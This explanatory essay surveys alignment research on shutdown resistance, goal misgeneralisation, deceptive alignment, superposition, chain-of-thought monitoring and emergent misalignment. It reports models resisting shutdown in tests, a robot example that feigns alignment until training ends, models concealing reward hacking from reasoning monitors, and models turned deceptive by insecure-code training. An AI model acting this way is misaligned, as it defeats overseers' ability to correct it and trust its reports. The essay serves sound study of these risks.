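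Resisting shutdown is also much less serious than causing a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* criticises Turner and colleagues for arguing only that agents will avoid shutdown, when the larger worry is that they will pursue their goals at humanity's expense. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar question about Thornley's first theorem. An agent might put a little effort into preventing shutdown and do nothing worse. The narrower conclusion still matters, because a system that people can't switch off is dangerous if anything else is wrong with it.

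### When the theory applies

Whether a system has an incentive to resist shutdown depends on its goal. None of the theorems involves human data, and several don't involve learning either. A planner with a hand-written goal, built like Stockfish but with a model of the world that included its own off switch, would have this incentive if it expected to achieve more of its goal by staying on.

The theory applies to a real system only if the system chooses its actions to bring about outcomes that come after the point when people might switch it off. A system that only predicts what a person would write next, or picks the move that looks best by some fixed rule, doesn't meet this condition, though it might still copy people who resist being stopped. The system's preferences over those outcomes must also be fairly consistent and favour continued operation. It must also understand that people can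 shut it down and be able to influence whether they do.

AlphaZero searches for winning moves, but its model of the world contains only a board. Thornley makes the same point about MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, which has no representation of people turning it off and no way to stop them. The good behaviour of such systems is therefore weak evidence against the theory that goal-directed systems seek power and resist shutdown.

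Language models know about off switches, and some have resisted shutdown in tests (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod*, 2026). But they have read a great deal about people and machines that fight to survive, so the tests alone can't show that the models were reasoning from a goal. The theorems can't settle this either, because they start with an agent that already has preferences and don't explain how training would produce them.

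## Do trained systems learn unintended goals even without human data?

Developers choose a neural network's reward, but they don't write a goal into the network. Training scores only what the network does, so goals that would lead to the same behaviour earn the same score.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same rewards. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

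Training may fail to produce the intended goal even when the training record contains enough information to identify it. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that cares only about pressing the button will press it just as often as one that cares about the lamp, so the reward creates no pressure to replace the first goal with the second.

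### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed a real network learning an unintended goal without human data. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

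The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal its training wasn't meant to teach. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved.

The agent still hit many coins by accident, because they lay in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

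Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent was aiming for by letting it pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The same training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the intended goal, one in the agent's behavior and one in the critic's estimates.

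These agents had read no human text, copied no human players and received no human ratings. People supplied the game and its reward, and the reward was correct. The experiment is therefore a clear case of agents learning an unintended goal without human data.

The problem was easy to fix in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and they kept relying on location until the training mazes spread the cheese over quite a large area.

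Developers also have to know which feature to vary. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line, but its training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

### Following a bad guide

Langosco's team designed its games to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that researchers came across in an agent built for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

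Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The bot was a program, so this experiment also involved no human data.

Shah and colleagues count a system as having learned an unintended goal if its behaviour fits a goal other than the intended one and it could do the intended task with a little adjustment. The system needs no internal representation of the goal, so a simple habit of moving right or following a bot can count. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about the dangers in the previous section, which concern systems that choose actions for their outcomes. They also note that they set up many of their examples deliberately, so the examples are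 little evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs.

### Networks that learn to search

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about a more capable kind of system, the optimiser, which searches through possible plans or actions for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Programmers wrote the search that makes Stockfish an optimiser, but a network might learn to search without anyone designing it to. It would then be a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", and its objective would be whatever had worked in training.

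Training might produce one because searching is a good way to cope with variety. In the paper's simple model, training has a budget of effort P to spread over N kinds of situation, each needing a different solution. Spending f(x) of the budget gives the network the ability to do x units of search itself, which it can apply in full to whatever situation it meets. The total effort that goes into each situation is then

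(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of built-in search uses 10 units of the training budget. With 5 kinds of situation, spending those 10 units on direct tuning would add 2 to each, so tuning is the better use of them. With 100 kinds, tuning would add only 0.1 to each, so built-in search is better. None of the model's many simplifying assumptions involves human data. Hubinger and colleagues add that learning to predict people could make built-in search more likely to develop, because a network that models how people plan might reuse that machinery to plan for itself.

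A learned optimiser with the wrong objective might behave well in training to keep that objective from being changed. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and gives three conditions for it. The system's objective must cover what happens after the next change to its weights, including what its later versions do. The system must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

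In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward for reaching corner A of a grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training gives it the intended objective, and it never visits B again. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, it keeps its own objective and can visit B on the other three. A robot that understood this would therefore appear to share its designers' goal until training ended.

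The 2019 paper offered this as a possibility for future systems but didn't demonstrate it. The CoinRun experiments don't either, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not show learned optimisation. Human data matters most to the second condition, because a language model's training text describes how developers train language models, whereas a CoinRun agent's observations contain nothing about its training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting access to such information, but they point out that a system could also learn it from the training process, if each small piece improved its score. Removing that text would probably make deceptive alignment harder to learn without ruling it out.

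### The evolution analogy

Evolution is the most familiar example of a search process that produced minds with goals of their own. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives. People mostly want other things, such as food, comfort and love. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century.

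Simple substitute goals also take less computation to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To decide not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who wants to avoid pain can skip that calculation.

The substitutes can fail when circumstances change. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented fast food and Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down similarly as they gain new options.

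This is a single case, and natural selection works on genes, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's standard. The essay argues that if minds like ours usually turned against that standard, we would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. This is a fair reply to the claim that a mismatch must end in disaster, but it doesn't show that people want what evolution selected for. A mismatch that has done little harm so far could also do more as technology gives people new choices.

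### Alien drives or human concepts?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they think training an AI is less like engineering than like growing a plant, which people can do with water and sunlight without understanding DNA. They argue that the AI will end up with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. In their view, the world that best satisfied those drives would be almost worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

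The first step, which is about training, is the one that human data might change. The later steps depend on extreme optimisation and power-seeking. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that copying people is enough. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on the book's website, warns that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", so an AI that seems friendly in situations like those in its training may not actually be friendly.

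The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model first learns from human text, so it has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding honest and helpful behavior. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the model's goals.

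He also cites models' behaviour up to late 2025. When they deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they were mostly pursuing goals that people could recognise, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model turning against people to pursue a truly alien goal. He argues that anyone who counts strange behaviour as evidence should also count the many times models behave well in new situations.

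Carlsmith concedes that a model can know what honesty means without caring about it. He finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives, though he thinks such systems could be safe anyway. The evolution analogy also gives a reason for caution about his reply. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but they knew what grandchildren were, and evolution still didn't give most people the main aim of having as many grandchildren as possible.

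*What Values May an AI Learn?* takes the doubt further by asking which of the available concepts a system would learn. It describes a chatbot whose critic learns from human feedback to predict reward. The critic could learn that answers score well when they match what the system believes, or that they score well when they match what the user believes. The system already keeps track of both sets of beliefs, so the two patterns are about equally simple. But raters sometimes reward a falsehood they believe and mark down a truth they don't, so the second pattern predicts reward better and tends to displace the first, honest one.

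In this example the human data supplies both the good concept and the mistaken ratings that favour the bad one. The essay's critic also starts from scratch, unlike today's language models. According to the essay, starting from human reasoning probably explains much of why current models are mostly nice, but this influence will probably fade as developers do more RL.

Training on human text doesn't remove the ambiguity in a set of examples either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values. In each one, the computer asked the user for the missing values and then answered. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher tended to ask a question such as "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but the examples also fitted the rule of always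 asking a question first.

Unintended goals appear in systems that never learned from people, so the problem depends on training in general. Human data probably changes which wrong goals are likely. An agent trained only on the video game CoinRun can confuse a coin with the end of a level, but it can't learn to tell users what they already believe. A language model can learn to do that, and it can also learn to be honest, which the CoinRun agent couldn't.

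### Would a hand-designed planner avoid the problem?

A planner with a hand-written goal has no learned goal that could be wrong. Stockfish maximizes the same score in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. But someone has to write the goal, which is impractical for human values, and the planner will exploit whatever the author leaves out. Giving up learning can also make a system much less skilled, as AlphaZero showed even in chess by defeating Stockfish.

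A compromise is to write the planner by hand and learn only the goal, by training one part of the system to predict the reward. Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because training would directly favour accurate predictions, even where a wrong one would have led to good behaviour. But the predictions could still be wrong in new situations. CoinRun's critic had learned to estimate reward, and a planner that used its estimates would presumably have headed for the wall.

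Shah and colleagues show that the problem doesn't require a neural network. Their example is an assistant that books flights for Alice by giving weights to cost, stops and night travel, then choosing the flight with the highest total. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. In one past choice, she took a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop daytime flight costing 8. Her true weights give these flights totals of −10, −12 and −13.

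Weights of +1, −5 and +2 also put Alice's choice first, with totals of 9, 1 and 3, and they fit her other recorded choice. An assistant that learned these weights would act as if Alice liked expensive night flights. Offered two non-stop flights, one by day for 3 and one by night for 9, it would book the night flight. This error comes from learning a goal from too few examples, and any kind of learning system can make it.

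Asking Alice a single question about night flights would rule out the wrong weights. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep every goal that fits its training and consult people whenever those goals conflict. They warn that this could make the system too cautious, because it may rarely find an action that fits all the remaining goals.

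## Are neural networks hard to understand because of their data?

Developers could look for unintended goals directly if they could read a trained network as easily as a program. Stockfish's programmers could open its code and find the weight it gave to king safety. A neural network stores the same kind of knowledge in a long list of unlabelled numbers. The best-known networks learn from human text, so one possible explanation for the difficulty is that this text is messy.

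A network's features and its reasoning can both be hard to understand, and human data affects them very differently. Features are the properties of the input that the network detects and uses, such as a curve in a picture or a threat to the king in chess. Reasoning is the steps that lead from a question to an answer.

### More features than neurons

Each neuron in a network combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Interpreting a network would be much easier if every neuron responded to only one feature. Some neurons in image networks do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated features.

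Researchers have studied an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents a feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate some interference between them.

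Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks and synthetic data. Each example was a list of numbers x, one for each feature. A feature was absent, with a value of 0, with some fixed probability, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network learns the weights W and offsets b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and without it, storing extra features never helps.

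In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number, h. It can set h to the first minus the second, then read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. If only the first is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly rebuilds (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, at 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the network correctly rebuilds (0, 0.5). But if both are present at those values, h is 0.3 and the network rebuilds (0.3, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.5).

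The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is present in 10% of examples, independently of the other, both are present in only 1%. The average squared error is then about 0.003 if the two features share the number and 0.031 if the network stores only the first. If both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.08.

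The trained networks stored more features when each feature was absent more often. With five features to store in two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important ones when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

No person wrote or rated any of this data. The networks used superposition because each feature was rare, and most features of the world are rare whether a writer or a camera records them. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, just as most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. The training method also affects superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), researchers trained networks on 10,240 synthetic features and made superposition strong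 or weak by changing the weight decay, a setting that normally keeps a network's weights small.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Human text isn't the reason that features share neurons, but it might well make the problem bigger, because it mentions an enormous number of rare things and a network trained on it has more features to fit in. It also determines what many of the features are, including those for the characters that a language model can enact.

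### A network that adds by rotating

A network can also be hard to understand because it has found a method that nobody expected. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The hours are numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

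The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those examples but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. It must therefore have learned a general method, but its answers did not show what that method was.

By analysing the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that the network was doing trigonometry. It turns each number n into an angle of wn, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. With k = 1, the number 100 becomes an angle of 318.6° and 20 becomes 63.7°. Together they make 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°, and 22.3° is the angle for 7. The network stores the angles as sines and cosines and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

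cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where the frequency w depends on k. The score is highest when c is correct, but with a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers. Removing those five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

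A simple program can generate all the data for this task, yet the trained network still took careful investigation to understand. The investigation succeeded, which is encouraging, but the network had only one layer and the task had an exact mathematical structure. A language model has many layers and does many tasks that nobody can define exactly.

Features are therefore hard to understand mainly because of training, whether or not the data comes from humans. The problem remains when a network is trained on random numbers or sums, but it largely goes away when a programmer writes the evaluation by hand. A large hand-written program can also be confusing, but its programmers chose the parts and can usually say what each one is for.

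### Would another learner share our concepts?

Once researchers have found a feature, they still have to recognise what it represents. That should be easier if different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Such convergence would also make the pointers problem less severe, since an AI's model of the world would be more likely to contain a match for the things people care about. Language models aren't a clean test of convergence, because they could have learned our concepts from our writing. AlphaZero learned chess entirely through self-play, so any human concept in its network was learned without data from human games.

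In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) worked with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to look for such concepts. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a human concept from the network's activations. Many concepts became predictable during training, although none were present at the start. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary, AlphaZero learned many human concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. McGrath and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect to find understandable concepts in a wider range of systems.

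A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero uses known concepts, then looked for concepts that people didn't already have. For each known concept, they found a direction in the network along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. On new positions, this held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, and 76% of the time for concepts taken from Stockfish. Strengthening a concept's direction made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better, which suggests that the network does use it.

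To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Any concept that explained the disagreement was probably one AlphaZero had learned late. AlphaZero's search compares many ways the game might continue, so the researchers looked for directions that consistently separated the continuation it chose from the ones it rejected. Each direction might represent the reason for the choice.

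The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. The earlier version trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers had expected many candidates to be familiar concepts or to apply to only one position, so the result doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

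The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. In the layer they studied, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of activity and human games produced 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. The team treats this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain additional concepts. But both counts come from AlphaZero's network, so the count for human games measures how the network responds to those games, not what the human players knew.

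Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and were then better at finding its moves. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the same side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that break human rules of thumb, because people have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions. The study shows that this kind of teaching is possible, but four players are too few to tell how often it would work.

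Both studies could have missed concepts alien to humans. McGrath and colleagues looked mainly for concepts people had already named, and Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach. Chess also makes it likely that humans and machines will share concepts. Any player who wants to win has to care about king safety, because checkmate ends the game. The human idea of privacy does not follow from any rule of chess or physics in this way.

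Two networks can use the same broad method but differ in the details. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different types of network trained on clock addition used very different numbers of frequencies, and that changing the training settings produced different internal circuits. It argues that they all share a more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) again found trigonometric identities, this time in a network that added numbers shown as images. A tool built to read one network may therefore fail on another, even if both have learned essentially the same method.

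There is decent evidence that learners converge on a concept when the task itself makes it useful. This gives some hope of understanding systems trained without human data, but much less reason to expect them to discover human values.

### Why language models reason in words

AlphaZero's search leaves a record of the moves it considered. A strong player can follow this record, but it doesn't explain why the network rated one position above another. Today's leading language models often write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer, and this is much more useful than AlphaZero's record.

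Language models can reason in words because they learned from people who wrote down their own reasoning in textbooks, proofs and arguments. Writing out the reasoning also helps a model solve problems. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next, so it can store intermediate results in the text. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. RL makes the chains of thought that lead to correct answers more likely. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's early work on this as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

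Readable reasoning makes oversight easier. A coding agent that plans to rewrite its tests may say so in its chain of thought, where a person or another model can catch it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety but warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

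Training on human text makes a model's reasoning easier to read, because the model learns to reason in human language. If a system learned to reason purely from rewards, with no human text, nothing in its training would lead it to use English or any other human language. It might develop a code that helped it solve problems but that we couldn't understand.

### How training can erode it

Pretraining makes readable reasoning possible, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A chain of thought that mixed languages received the same reward as one in a single language if both reached the same answer. This is a mild example, since a bilingual reader could still have followed much of the reasoning, but making the next model easier to read took both more human data and a change in the reward.

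A chain of thought can also be readable and still leave out what matters. Google found this in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), says that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating much less. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

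In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty on the reasoning probably made it stop mentioning them in the first run. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because the model's words were a proxy for its behaviour and the penalty changed the words without fixing the behaviour.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to protect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative. A model that can solve problems without writing any reasoning may leave nothing to read, and one that can control what its written reasoning looks like could use that ability to hide something.

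The study found that models with better pretraining, measured by how well they predict text, reason better without written steps. Some changes to a network's design also improved this ability. RL and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

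The pretraining result complicates the idea that human text protects us. Learning from human text gives a model readable language to reason in, but a model that learns from it very well also depends less on writing its reasoning down.

The evidence on how much models can control their chains of thought is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control. Larger models had somewhat more, but control fell quickly with further training after pretraining and with more time to think. The later study found that RL can increase control, so the effect probably depends on how a developer carries out the RL. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, and nobody noticed how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

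The erosion appears to have begun in recent models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job, and finds no promising replacement. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's testing that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

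If chains of thought stop being informative, overseers will have to rely more on a model's behavior and internal activations. To interpret those activations, they will have to separate features that share neurons, in networks vastly larger than the one that learned to add.

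## What does a model take over from the human text it imitates?

A language model gets a readable language to reason in from human text, and it also learns how people behave. People write mostly about people, so a network that predicts their writing well has to learn the behavior of many kinds of people, including liars and bullies. Developers then train it to act like one helpful assistant, but what it learned about everyone else remains in the network.

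### How prediction teaches a model to play characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which a model that had only been pretrained continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished passage, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model must somehow represent what each character wants and knows.

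Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call a simulated character a persona. Their persona selection model, which they present as a statement of an older idea, holds that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many different characters, drawn from real people, fiction and accounts of AI systems. They claim that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and that its traits then largely explain how the product behaves.

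A pretrained model can play a helpful assistant before anyone trains it to. Researchers give it a transcript in which a user talks to such an assistant, and it predicts what the assistant would say next. Further training makes helpful and accurate answers more likely, but on this account the network is still generating a character's dialogue.

Training selects among characters in a way that resembles updating on evidence. Suppose a network assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 2% to it being a saboteur. A careful programmer would leave a serious security hole in 1% of programs, and a saboteur in 50%. After training on one insecure program, the two characters are about equally likely. After two, the probability of the saboteur is about 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code to show a class, both characters would have written it, and the probabilities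 would hardly change.

Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat training as only this kind of updating. Still, the example shows why it is misleading to imagine one definite person inside the network. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* points out that a predictor works with a range of possible sources for a text and is usually uncertain which one produced it.

### Evidence that the Assistant is a character

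Some evidence comes from assistants talking as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would have rewarded such a claim, but a human shopkeeper might naturally make it.

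Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to hide this goal, and gave the user an ordinary answer. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded that goal. More likely, the network had to supply a secret goal for an AI character and used the best-known one. The completion is not evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that it did.

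A model's human turns of phrase could be superficial, so evidence from inside the network is more valuable. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into separate features. Features found in a pretrained network usually keep their meaning after later training. Some respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and artificially strengthening them makes the Assistant sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much carries over.

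Other behaviour doesn't look human. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its reasoning, answered "No" and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network portraying its character badly, much as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will pass the mistake on to a character. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal.

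A harder case involves text that the Assistant doesn't write. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a probability problem (heads) or work out how to poison a city's water (tails). The message stops just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained network behind the model typically gave each result about a 50% chance. Later training had therefore changed what the network predicted for events outside the Assistant's control. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced predictions for the rest of the text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

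### Does anything besides the persona have aims?

If the persona were the only thing with aims, aligning an assistant would mean giving one character good intentions, and developers know a lot about characters. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views on whether the network has aims of its own. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

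Training might build a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be misled either way, but a developer who checked each character for dishonesty would miss the switch to Bob.

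AlphaZero learned to pursue an outcome without any human character to draw on, and Marks and colleagues cite such game-playing systems as proof that training by reward can create this ability from scratch. They expect language models to adapt characters already learned from human text instead, because that is an easier way to do well in training. They say this could change as developers scale up the later stages of training, though they did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when those stages grew substantially.

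### How one bad habit brings others

The theory's most important test comes from an accidental discovery. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. When training on a narrow kind of bad example produces broad bad behaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment.

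*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of open-ended test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Control models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must have come from what the request implied about whoever wrote the code.

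When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and worded the test questions like the teaching requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but cites earlier work that found none in the open model Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

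Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the activity of the model's features before and after training on bad advice or insecure code, then tested the effect of each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm and satire.

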